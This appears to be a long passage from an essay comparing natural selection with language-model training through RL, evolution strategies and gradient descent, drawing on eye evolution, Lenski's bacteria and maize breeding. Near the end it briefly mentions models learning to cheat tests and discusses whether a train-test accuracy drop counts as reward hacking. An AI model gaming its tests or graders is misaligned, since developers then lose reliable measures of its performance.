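Real training solves each stage only roughly. The theorem allows for errors, but with C = 6, β = 1 and 250 stages, the KL divergence between the policy and the exact solution of a stage must stay below about 0.000000006 nats. This condition is sufficient, so training may succeed without meeting it. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per stage. Their full guarantees also apply only to a simplified setting, where training adjusts a single layer of weights on fixed features and treats each answer as one unit. The theory is a good reason to try resets, but developers cannot use it to predict how much a particular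 large model will benefit.

An output that has almost stopped appearing is in some ways like a gene that a population has lost, because neither can benefit from its advantage. An output with a probability of 0.1% has an 85% chance of never appearing in a run that draws 160 answers to its prompt. But the loss of a gene is more final, since updates to shared weights can make a rare output common again, and a developer can reload an earlier copy of the model. Resetting the reference model doesn't restore the output, because the new reference gives it the same low probability, so resets help only if they begin before the collapse.

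### The eye as a calculation in compound growth

Nilsson and Pelger modelled the evolution of an eye as a series of small changes that compound. The model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch deepens into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms. Nilsson and Pelger calculated that this would take 1,829 changes of 1% in a length, a width or the density of protein. If all these changes increased a single length, it would become about 80 million times as long (1.01^1,829).

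To convert this into generations, they multiplied three deliberately low figures. Heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit, is 0.5. The strength of selection is 0.01, which means that individuals one standard deviation above average leave 1% more offspring. The standard deviation is 1% of the average. The average therefore changes by

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 0.005% per generation. At that rate, each step of 1% takes about 199 generations, and the whole eye takes about 364,000. With selection at 0.08, the median among the wild populations described earlier, it would take about 45,000.

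The calculation assumes every condition for compounding: selection always favours sharper sight, heritable variation never runs out, and nothing undoes earlier progress. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that the calculation is a theoretical model, though often called a simulation, and that real eyes need not have followed its gradual, linear path. The calculation is strong evidence that weak selection has had enough time to produce an eye if these conditions held, but it does not test whether they did.

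The writer David Berlinski attacked the model in the magazine *Commentary*, in an essay that Nemonemini (2003) reposted as *Berlinski--A Scientific Scandal Part II From Commentary*. He objected that the paper does not show the calculations behind the 1,829 steps, keeps selection constant although the value of better sight must change along the way, and ignores costs such as rebuilding the skull to make room for an eye. He also complained that well-known authors had described a computer simulation that did not exist. He was right about the simulation, and Nilsson had confirmed this to him by letter.

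Berlinski's main argument is that the model contains no random variation. He compares eye evolution to changing the word "at" into "do" by way of "ao". Planning the changes takes two steps, while drawing letters at random takes 26 × 26, or 676, attempts on average. But that figure applies only if both letters have to be right at the same time. If selection keeps "ao" once it appears, each letter takes 26 attempts on average, or 52 in total. For ten letters, the average is 260 attempts if selection keeps each correct letter and about 141 trillion if all ten have to be right at once.

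The outcome therefore depends on whether the intermediate stages are useful enough for selection to keep them. For the shape of the eye they probably are, since a slightly deeper cup forms a slightly better image. Berlinski still has a point about time, because the model assumes useful variation is always present and so leaves out the time it takes to arise.

In a 2007 undergraduate thesis, the physics student Dov Rhodes used genetic algorithms, which simulate mutation and selection on a computer, to try to estimate how much such simplifications matter. According to the abstract, which appears in *Rhodes detona a pesquisa de Nilsson e Pelger* (2013), he concluded that ignoring paths that lead only to a local optimum makes the estimate at least five times too low. This is weak evidence, but multiplying 364,000 generations by five still gives only 1.8 million, far fewer than the 100 million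 or so that Worden estimates animals have had since the Cambrian began.

In *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, Chang, Abalusi and colleagues varied the assumptions and compared the results with the fossil record. Their preliminary analysis supports Nilsson and Pelger's estimate, but they warn that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. An animal also needs nerves and a brain that can use the image.

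### Lenski's bacteria

The best record of real selection over tens of thousands of generations comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, laboratory staff move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over six to seven generations, before the food runs out. The staff also regularly freeze samples, so they can revive the ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

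After 10,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew almost 50% faster than the ancestor in these competitions, and after 50,000 they grew about 70% faster. The first fifth of that period produced roughly two-thirds of the gain. But the bacteria were still improving, and Lenski and his colleagues found that a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, fits the data better than a curve that levels off.

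The growth advantage increased by an average of only about 0.001% per generation over 50,000 generations. The experiment meets the conditions for compounding unusually well, since the environment hardly changes and new mutations keep appearing. The gains still became smaller, so multiplying the early rate by the number of generations would have given a total several times too high.

### Long RL runs

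RL runs on language models also tend to make their largest gains early. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes performance with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then approaches a ceiling as the developer uses more computing power. Part of this shape comes from measuring success in percentages instead of log-odds, which makes progress near 100% look slower than it is but doesn't explain a ceiling far below 100%.

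NVIDIA's long training run started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that could already write out its reasoning. Over eight stages, average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Progress stalled several times, and the researchers restarted it with resets and changes to the setup, so the large total gain did not come from repeating the same step indefinitely.

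*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps of similar training. It compared the original recipe, which draws 16 outputs per prompt, with one that draws 512.

| Training after the plateau | Outputs per prompt | Hours | Maths score | Code score | Puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 225 steps | 16 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
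| 535 steps | 16 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 134 steps | 512 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 191 steps | 512 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to correct outputs that the program fails to sample. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 outputs, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. When the sampled outputs receive more reward than penalty overall, the update lowers the probability of everything outside the sample, including correct answers. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small samples caused some correct tokens to lose probability, while a very large sample made all of them more likely.

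In this respect a small group acts somewhat like a small population, in which good variants can disappear by chance. But Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their view that plateaus come from the algorithm. The larger groups clearly restarted progress, though all three scores rose by little more than one to two points.

*What Broke & Why* gives a different explanation for plateaus, in which a run levels off once RL has strengthened nearly all the successful behaviour the original model could produce. Further training then mostly wastes computing power. The logs can help distinguish a saturated run like this from a collapse. In a collapse, the outputs in each group become identical early on, whereas in a saturated run they still vary while the average score stays near a ceiling. The two explanations can both be true, since larger groups make more of the model's rare successes available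 for training.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model of 14 billion weights on mathematics for 200 steps, then compared the variety of its solutions with the original model's on 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original. This doesn't prove that RL invented those strategies, because a strategy that the original uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of samples of 16 attempts.

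Because it had lost variety, the trained model solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts on most mathematics tests, though it solved more at the first attempt. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, RL improved both figures, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. According to Cheng and colleagues, the results differ because RL makes a rare strategy more common if it also works on the training problems, and can suppress it if it does not.

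Some runs do not plateau within the period tested. *PRISM* (2026) gave models additional training on selected data before RL, and several were still improving after hundreds of RL steps. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) studied agents that learn by acting in simulated environments. With standard settings, the agents stopped improving before 10 billion interactions. When more than a million copies of the environment ran in parallel, they kept improving up to a trillion interactions. The researchers kept the learning rate and the size of each small batch the same and increased only the number of optimization steps, so the longer improvement did not require larger individual steps.

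The thousands of steps in a run may matter mainly because they lead the model to better outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trained a small model with RL for more than a thousand steps, then returned to the original model and trained it to imitate only the outputs from the last RL step. This recovered nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and logic puzzles, using 0.1% of the full run's outputs. In one test, 100 imitation updates on a final batch of 4,096 outputs were enough. The model reached those outputs gradually over the full run, but a copy of the original model could then learn from them and improve almost as much in far fewer steps.

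## Correcting for blind variation and computed gradients

The comparison so far has mostly covered how quickly an existing variant or behaviour becomes common. Evolution and training differ more in how they find new changes. Mutations arise whether or not they help, while a training program computes which weight changes would lower the loss before it makes any.

### What a gradient provides

Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the model would show how each weight affects the loss, but a model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion extra runs. Backpropagation finds the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, which together take roughly as much computation as three forward passes. The backward pass starts at the output and works out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to the loss. This solves the credit assignment problem, which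 is to find out which parts of a system were responsible for a result.

A small step directly down the gradient lowers the loss more than any other step of the same length. Mutations aren't guided by information about which changes would improve fitness. An organism's number of offspring depends on its whole genome and on luck, so that number doesn't show which genes were responsible.

Evolution strategies (ES) train a neural network without backpropagation, relying on blind variation much as natural selection does. The program makes n copies of the model, adds small random numbers to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights by an average of these perturbations, counting those from copies with above-average scores positively and the others negatively.

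### The cost of doing without a gradient

Suppose a model has d weights and the gradient of its score is g. Choose d directions at right angles to one another, with a random overall orientation. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the slopes along these directions add up to |g|², the squared length of the gradient. No direction is special, so each accounts for |g|²/d on average. A program that measures the slope along only n of them therefore captures an average of

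(n/d) × |g|².

Independent random perturbations are almost at right angles to each other when n is much smaller than d, so the result also holds for ES. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives a formula for the share of an ES step's squared length that lies along the gradient. If the score changes linearly and the program measures it without noise, the share is (n + 2)/(d + n + 1), which is close to n/d when n is large but far below d.

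For example, suppose a model has 100 weights, each with a slope of 0.1, so the squared gradient is 1. Four random directions capture 0.04 of it on average, which gives a slope of about 0.2 along the best direction the program can find. If the slope in any direction falls by 1 for each unit of distance, the best step along the true gradient raises the score by 0.5, and the best step along the estimate raises it by 0.02, or 4% as much. Using eight directions would double both the gain and the number of model runs.

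With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, n/d is about one in 230 million. By this argument, ES should be hopeless for language models.

Keeping only the best copy, instead of averaging, wastes even more information. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) proves that the expected progress of the best of n random perturbations grows only as √(2 ln n). The best of 30 is typically about 2.0 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The theorem also shows that this progress does not depend on the number of weights. This is consistent with the n/d rule, which concerns the harm from moving weights in irrelevant directions. The winning perturbation moves more weights in such directions when the model is larger.

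### Reinforcement learning is blind only about outputs

RL falls between mutation and a fully computed gradient. The policy samples outputs without information about which will earn a reward, so a correct answer with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 attempts, however many weights the model has. Once a correct answer appears, backpropagation computes how each weight affected its probability, and the update can adjust all the weights accordingly.

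RL remains blind to which parts of an answer mattered. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer. If one line of a long proof was decisive, the update reinforces the other lines just as much, and the effects of those other lines cancel only over many answers.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution strategies (ES) have an advantage over reinforcement learning (RL) here. RL makes a random choice at every token, so the noise builds up over a long answer. In the paper's version of ES, each copy of the model always picks its most probable next token, and the only randomness is the single perturbation of its weights. The noise therefore grows with the number of weights rather than the length of the answer.

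### Recombination and averaging over a batch

Sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once. Suppose N haploid organisms have d genes, each with two equally common versions, and exchange genes freely. Carriers of the better version of one gene then have, on average, the same mix of other genes as the rest of the population, so any difference in average number of offspring between the two groups is due to that gene or to luck. Selection can therefore raise the share of the better version of every gene in the same generation.

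Luck moves all these shares too. If the genes have equal and independent effects, the squared change from selection divided by the typical squared change from drift is

NV/d,

where V is the variance in relative fitness. With N = 10,000, d = 1,000 and s = 0.01 for every gene, V is 0.025 and the ratio is 0.25. This is the n/d rule again, with organisms in place of perturbations. The factor V appears because genes explain only a small part of the variation in offspring numbers, while in the simplest case of ES the perturbations explain all the variation in scores. Here d counts only the genes that vary in the population, which are far fewer than the bases in its DNA.

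Recombination keeps the test working in later generations. Without it, the most successful organisms pass on their genomes whole, so bad versions of genes spread along with good ones, and good versions in separate lineages compete with each other. MacKay's model, described earlier, shows how much faster a population can improve with recombination.

Averaging gradients over a batch has a similar effect, because the peculiarities of single examples cancel and what they have in common remains. But each example provides a separate gradient value for every weight, whereas an organism provides one fitness value for its whole genome. Recombination can also break up genes that work only together. Backpropagation computes each slope with the other weights at their current values, and the updated model keeps all the weights together.

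### Tests of evolution strategies on language models

Earlier researchers had used ES on models with at most a few million weights, often using populations in the thousands. Qiu and colleagues used it to train every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 perturbations per step. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each method scored the same total number of training examples. GRPO used groups of 30 answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

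| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

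The lead over RL was much smaller in later work. Hoy and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights, also with a population of 30. After 300 steps, the model solved 78.6% of Countdown problems when trained with ES and 74.5% with GRPO. ES was also ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps, however, it was behind GRPO on chemistry, at 68.1% against 74.9%. ES can clearly compete with RL on such tasks, but Countdown with the older models seems to have been an unusually favourable test.

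Pretraining needs far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. They made this feasible by building each perturbation of a weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. The largest populations reached the lowest loss, 3.40 bits per byte of text, and a population of 2 did much worse. A model of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation reached 3.58, but it had a different architecture and was trained with plain SGD, so these results are not a direct comparison of the two methods. The largest ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run.

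Fine-tuning appears to need larger populations partly because of how programs process the scores. A common method subtracts the population's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. With only two scores, this always gives plus and minus the same number, so a trivial difference moves the weights as far as a large one. In July 2026, Cho and Han tested this in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on school maths problems and sorting questions by type. They used two pairs of perturbations per step, adding and subtracting the same random numbers within each pair, and took the difference between each pair's scores.

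With normalization, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, accuracy improved in five and did not collapse in the sixth, the smallest model on maths, which probably started out too weak to benefit. Ba and colleagues found normalization important for good results, but their main comparison used 32 perturbations, enough to estimate the standard deviation fairly reliably, so both findings can be right.

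### Solution coverage

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026) compared the range of mathematics problems that models trained with ES or RL can solve when they get many attempts. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. ES models usually matched RL models at two attempts per problem and solved more when given further attempts. With enough attempts, some RL models solved fewer problems than the model they started from, but no ES model did.

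They counted the problems that a Qwen 2.5 maths model with 7 billion weights gained or lost the ability to solve through training.

| Test | Gained with ES | Gained with RL | Lost with ES | Lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

The RL model in this table came from another research group, so differences in the training setup may explain some of the gap. Several of the researchers also helped develop ES for language models. But Ba and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern with matched computing budgets. On average, GRPO improved first-attempt accuracy more than ES, while ES solved more problems within 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school maths, the GRPO model solved fewer problems than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

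A policy gradient favours outputs that are already probable (see the section on matching quantities), and this can crowd out rarer correct answers. ES does not weight its updates by an output's probability. Hayes and colleagues also point out that ES rewards weights whose close neighbours score well too, and they think this preserves a broader range of solutions.

### Why 30 perturbations can be enough

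The n/d rule correctly describes the direction of these ES steps. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, a step moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient. Hoy and colleagues found that the total distance closely matched the prediction for a random walk. Their formula gives a distance of 87 for the first 100 steps on Countdown, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0.

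The rule fails as a prediction of progress because it assumes that movement in every irrelevant direction does equal harm. After pretraining, most small random changes to the weights barely affect the score. Suppose the score curves downward equally in r directions, including that of the gradient, and is flat in all the others. An ES step that moves a distance a along the gradient also moves about a/√n at random in each other direction. Only the movement in the r curved directions costs anything, and its squared length is about a²r/n. If the program measures scores without noise and chooses the best step size, an ES step gains about

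1/(1 + r/n)

as much as the best step along the true gradient. If all d directions are curved, this is close to n/d. In the earlier example with 100 weights and four perturbations, it is about 4%. If only four directions are curved, it is 50%, and adding a billion weights that have no effect on the score would not change it.

Dailey and colleagues tested a more general version of this model. On a Sudoku task, the gain per step rose with population size and then levelled off at around 30 perturbations, even though the random movement kept shrinking in larger populations. For much of the training, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the original, so simple selection would have failed, but ES kept improving the original.

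This is possible because random perturbations of billions of weights all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences still show which directions are better. An asexual population in which every mutant was less fit than its parent would not adapt. Moving a small distance towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, but not as well as averaging.

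*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) studied how pretraining affects the chance that a random change to a model's weights improves it. In Qwen 2.5 models, the share of random changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Near an untrained model, such improvements are extremely rare. The paper's simplest training method tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 models and combines their answers by vote. It roughly matched PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation, but each answer requires running 50 models, and some of the improvement was only in formatting.

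*Hyper-ES* (2026), by contrast, argues that the useful direction is barely detectable with a limited population, which makes direct ES ineffective and unstable at this scale. It proposes searching a much smaller set of directions that are relevant to the task. The paper is right that the direction is hard to detect, but the results with 30 perturbations show that a model can learn despite poor alignment. The warning seems more relevant to pretraining, where a model has to learn many things at once and r is probably very large.

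The irrelevant movement may still damage other skills. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Ba and colleagues think such losses come more from overfitting to small training sets than from the distance moved. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task, so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

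### Genomes and weights

A model's weights directly determine the probability of each output, so one training step can make a particular sentence less likely. A genome influences behaviour indirectly, by shaping how a body grows and how a brain learns. The human genome's 3 billion or so bases can store at most about 6 billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately. If selection favours a fear of snakes, it has to act through genes that affect the development of the senses, emotions or learning.

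Most of what an animal learns also disappears when it dies, unless others copy it. A generation of such animals is like a slight change to a training recipe followed by thousands of complete training runs. Each run affects the next change only through the number of offspring the animal leaves. A training step, by contrast, starts from everything the model has already learned.

This doesn't necessarily make a generation weaker, because a small genetic change that improves learning can affect everything an animal does later. The contrast is less clear for bacteria, which learn very little, and for language models, which can pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. But for animals that learn a lot, counting generations as training steps compares changes to a learning process with changes to what that process produces.

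### The exchange rate between a generation and a step

Blind variation makes little difference when a behaviour or variant is already fairly common. In that case, one RL update can match a generation of selection with an s of about 1%, as in the runs by Li and colleagues.

The exchange rate changes greatly when evolution has to wait for a mutation. At the mammalian mutation rate given earlier, a particular change to a particular DNA base arises about once every 15,000 generations in a population of 10,000 diploids. If the mutation gives a 1% advantage, only about one in 50 such mutations reaches fixation. The average wait for one that does is therefore about 750,000 generations, compared with the 2,000 or so it needs to spread. If any of 1,000 mutations would serve as well, the wait falls to 750 generations. Gradient-based training has no such wait, as long as the loss already slopes in the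 useful direction.

For blind weight changes, the ES formula gives the number of steps needed to match the gain from one step along the exact gradient. The table assumes 30 perturbations per step.

| Directions that affect the score, r | ES steps per exact gradient step |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 |
| 3,000 | about 100 |
| 1 million | about 33,000 |
| 7 billion | about 230 million |

RL also relies on an estimate of the gradient. By the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, an RL update whose noise scale is 20 times its batch size achieves 1/21 of the possible gain. An ES step with 30 perturbations and r = 600 achieves the same fraction, which helps explain how ES can keep up with RL in fine-tuning without computing a gradient.

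## Correcting for fixed and changing objectives

Small steps add up to a large change only if they keep going in the same direction. Selection on a wild population can reverse when the weather or a predator changes, while a training run often uses the same loss throughout.

Suppose gene A starts at a share of 50%. The table compares a steady advantage with one that changes sign every generation, ignoring drift.

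| Selection on A | Change in log-odds over 100 generations | Share after 100 generations | Share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +5% | +4.9 | 99% | practically 100% |
| +5% and −5% in turn | −0.13 | 47% | 22% |
| +6% and −4% in turn | +0.87 | 71% | 99.98% |
| Always +1% | +1.0 | 73% | 99.995% |

The alternating 5% advantage and disadvantage almost cancel. Because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975, A loses a quarter of a percent relative to its rival every two generations. In general, the average gain in log-odds per generation is roughly the average of s minus half its variance. In the third row, s averages 0.01, and this small lasting bias is enough to take A close to fixation even though selection opposes A half the time.

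If the +6% and −4% generations come in random order, the bias toward A takes about 32 generations to outgrow the fluctuations. The same calculation applies to a weak gradient in noisy batches. After only ten generations, A would be less common than it started 38% of the time.

### Fluctuating selection in the field

Bell reviewed long-running studies of wild populations and found that the standard deviation of s over time was usually larger than its average, so selection often reversed. On one of the Galápagos islands, a drought in 1976–77 left finches with mostly large, tough seeds, and their beaks became deeper. Heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and within a few years the beaks had returned to roughly their old size. In a pond crustacean that has to time its dormancy to avoid fish, s averaged 0.017 with a standard deviation of 0.097. The ratio of average to standard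 deviation is almost the same as in the +6% and −4% example.

Some of the apparent variation in s comes from errors in counting animals. Bell thinks these errors probably inflated the largest figures, such as a standard deviation of 0.65 for the survival of brown snails relative to others. But studies of water fleas that corrected for sampling error still gave standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.2.

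Genome surveys also find that selection fluctuates. *The genomic scale of fluctuating selection in a natural plant population* (Kelly, 2022) followed about 1.86 million genetic variants in a population of yellow monkeyflowers for 23 generations. Fluctuating selection best explained the changes in 1,796 variants, and steady selection in only 40. Drift is an unlikely explanation, because variants on different chromosomes rose and fell in frequency together. Variants linked to large leaves and late flowering became more common in some years and less common in others. The count of 40 understates steady selection, because a strongly favoured variant soon replaces its alternatives and then no longer appears as a variant. *The genome-wide signature of short-term temporal selection* (Lynch, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a ten-year survey of water fleas, reports that average selection coefficients were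 near zero but varied significantly over time.

Selection on some traits mostly keeps the same direction from year to year. In a wild bird population described in *Speeding Up Microevolution*, selection favoured earlier breeding in 29 of 35 annual estimates. *The magnitude of selection on growth varies among years and increases under warming conditions in a subarctic seabird* notes that selection on the timing of events like breeding in birds and mammals tends to change more in strength than in direction. Yearly reversals are also compatible with the hundreds of steady sweeps in the ancient-DNA study, because a bias too small to detect over 23 generations can outweigh them after several hundred.

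### Frequency dependence and arms races

Selection can also change because the population itself changes. Suppose parasites specialise in whichever type of host is most common, so that a rare type has an advantage. If its selection coefficient is

s = 0.05 × (1 − 2p),

where p is its share, it has a 5% advantage while it is very rare, none at 50% and a 5% disadvantage when it is nearly universal. Its share rises to 50% and stays there. Anyone who measured s at the start and multiplied it by the number of generations would have predicted fixation. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

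With a delay, the shares of host types can cycle. When host type A is common, parasites that attack A spread. A then declines, type B takes over, and parasites that attack B spread. Selection may be strong in every generation, yet the log-odds of A return to their starting value after a full cycle.

An arms race between predators and prey can instead push a trait in one direction for a long time. If hares and foxes both become 10% faster, the foxes may catch as many hares as before. Selection favoured running faster than the current opponent, and neither species has improved at that. Biologists named this pattern after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. It may be common, since Bell notes that many genes with strong signs of directional selection govern the contest between hosts and pathogens.

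### A century of selection on maize

Biology also has a case in which people kept the objective fixed for over a century. In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began testing whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. He started four lines from one variety, Burr's White, at the University of Illinois, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Every generation, the breeders analyse individual ears and plant seed from about the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60 (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

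This is very strong selection. Keeping the best fifth of the ears gives a KL divergence of −ln(0.2), or 1.6 nats per ear chosen. For a wild population with the median selection slope of 0.08, the divergence is about 0.003 nats, roughly 500 times less.

The table combines results from Dudley, *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, and Heller's *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (2018).

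| Line | At the start | After 100 generations | Evidence of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High protein | 11% | 32% | No upward trend since 1978 |
| Low protein | 11% | 4% | No progress after generation 76 |
| High oil | 4.7% | 20% | No gain between 2000 and 2010 |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 1% | No progress after generation 76 |

By generation 61, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines was 34 times the typical variation among the original ears. The high-oil line gained 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 per generation between generations 59 and 100. The early rate is about half a standard deviation per generation, roughly a hundred times the rate Nilsson and Pelger assumed for the eye. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the divergence in oil, and none accounted for more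 than 2% of it.

The low lines clearly reached a limit. The low-oil line had so little oil left that the standard method could no longer measure it, and seeds from both low lines germinated poorly.

Researchers disagree about whether the high lines have reached a limit. Dudley concluded in 2007 that neither had, whereas Heller, with 11 more generations of data on the high-protein line, found that protein had stopped rising about 40 years earlier. They disagree partly because they compared different periods. Dudley cites trials in which protein rose from 22.8% in generation 67 to 26.9% in generation 99, but that span begins about a decade before Heller's plateau. Changes of instrument, a flood in 2015 and a season without fertilizer also make the recent figures hard to interpret. The high-protein line has probably levelled off at around 30% protein.

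Protein leveled off even though there was still variation to select on. The ears differ in protein as much as ever, and protein fell when the breeders took seed from generation 100 and began selecting for low protein. So a fixed objective and a supply of variation are not always enough for progress to continue.

Even with a fixed objective, the response depended on the environment. Around generation 53 the breeders began adding nitrogen fertilizer, and the high-protein line's gain per generation nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. Dudley's explanation is that plants with genes for high protein could not show the effect of those genes until they had enough nitrogen.

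### How fixed training objectives are

Training objectives range from ones as steady as the maize breeders' to ones that shift with the model itself.

| Objective | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The formula and, mostly, the text | The mix of texts, if developers adjust it |
| Frozen reward model | The score of any given output | How well the score matches what people want |
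| Checkable task reward | Which answers count as correct | Which tasks still provide a signal |
| Self-play | The rules of the game | The opponent |
| Reward revised by developers | Only what the developers leave alone | The score itself |

The pretraining loss is closest to the maize experiment. A frozen reward model is just as constant, because it gives an output the same score on the first step and the last. But it learned from people's judgements of an earlier model's outputs, so its scores become less reliable as the policy starts to produce other kinds of output.

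In RL with a checkable reward, the correct answer to a maths problem stays fixed, but the pressure the problem puts on the model changes as the model improves. Once the model solves the problem on every attempt, training on it has no further effect. RL on a fixed set of problems therefore weakens over time unless developers add harder ones.

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, which makes selection frequency-dependent. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock too often trains its opponent to play paper, and the two can keep cycling through the same strategies. Self-play has produced large gains in chess and Go because a skill that beats one opponent there usually beats others too. Developers can check whether a model is improving or cycling by having it play frozen earlier versions, much as Lenski's laboratory revives ancestral bacteria to compete with their descendants.

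Developers may also retrain the reward model, rewrite the grading instructions or change a test that models have learned to cheat. These revisions resemble fluctuating selection, but developers usually make them for a reason.

### Query drift

Other things can still change during training when the objective is fixed and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (August 2026), Zhou, Meng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight model on a fixed set of about 8,500 maths problems. A KL penalty kept the model's answers close to those of the reference model.

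A language model assigns a probability to any text, including the problem it is about to solve, so it has an implied distribution over questions. Zhou and colleagues measured how far this distribution moved. They estimated that the KL divergence reached 0.97 for questions but only 0.06 for answers. The reward was not based on the wording of the questions, but their probabilities changed because they depend on the same weights as the answers.

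When Zhou and colleagues moved the penalty from the answers to the questions, the divergence was only 0.004 for questions and rose to 0.10 for answers. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems increased from 69% to 81%, averaged over low and normal sampling randomness. Removing both penalties made training fail.

They describe the drift as a change in the training environment. That seems too strong, since the program kept drawing the same problems and grading them in the same way. The drift is better understood as a side effect, like the longer wings of birds selected for body mass. It is still a useful warning that a penalty on one kind of change can leave another kind almost unrestricted. It is unclear how general the effect is, because the experiments covered only mathematics and one family of models.

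Their baseline runs also show that even when a reward is correct and unchanging, it can stop being a reliable measure of how well the model does on new problems. The model kept earning high rewards on the training problems, but its accuracy on test problems dropped from about 75% to 58% at the last checkpoint, after 240 steps. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like overfitting, because the model was not exploiting any known error in the grader.

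### Training as selective breeding

Training arguably resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose the objective, whereas nobody chose what natural selection favours. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, and developers decide which texts, tasks and graders a model trains on. People bred dogs from wolves largely by keeping the animals that behaved well around humans, so survival in the wild would be an odd measure of how well the breeding worked. On this view, the best evidence about training is how closely bred animals and plants match what their breeders wanted.

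Comparing training to selective breeding corrects a real weakness in the usual analogy to natural selection, because developers choose the objective, as breeders do. Developers also have finer tools than breeders, since they can grade a single sentence and do not have to wait for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

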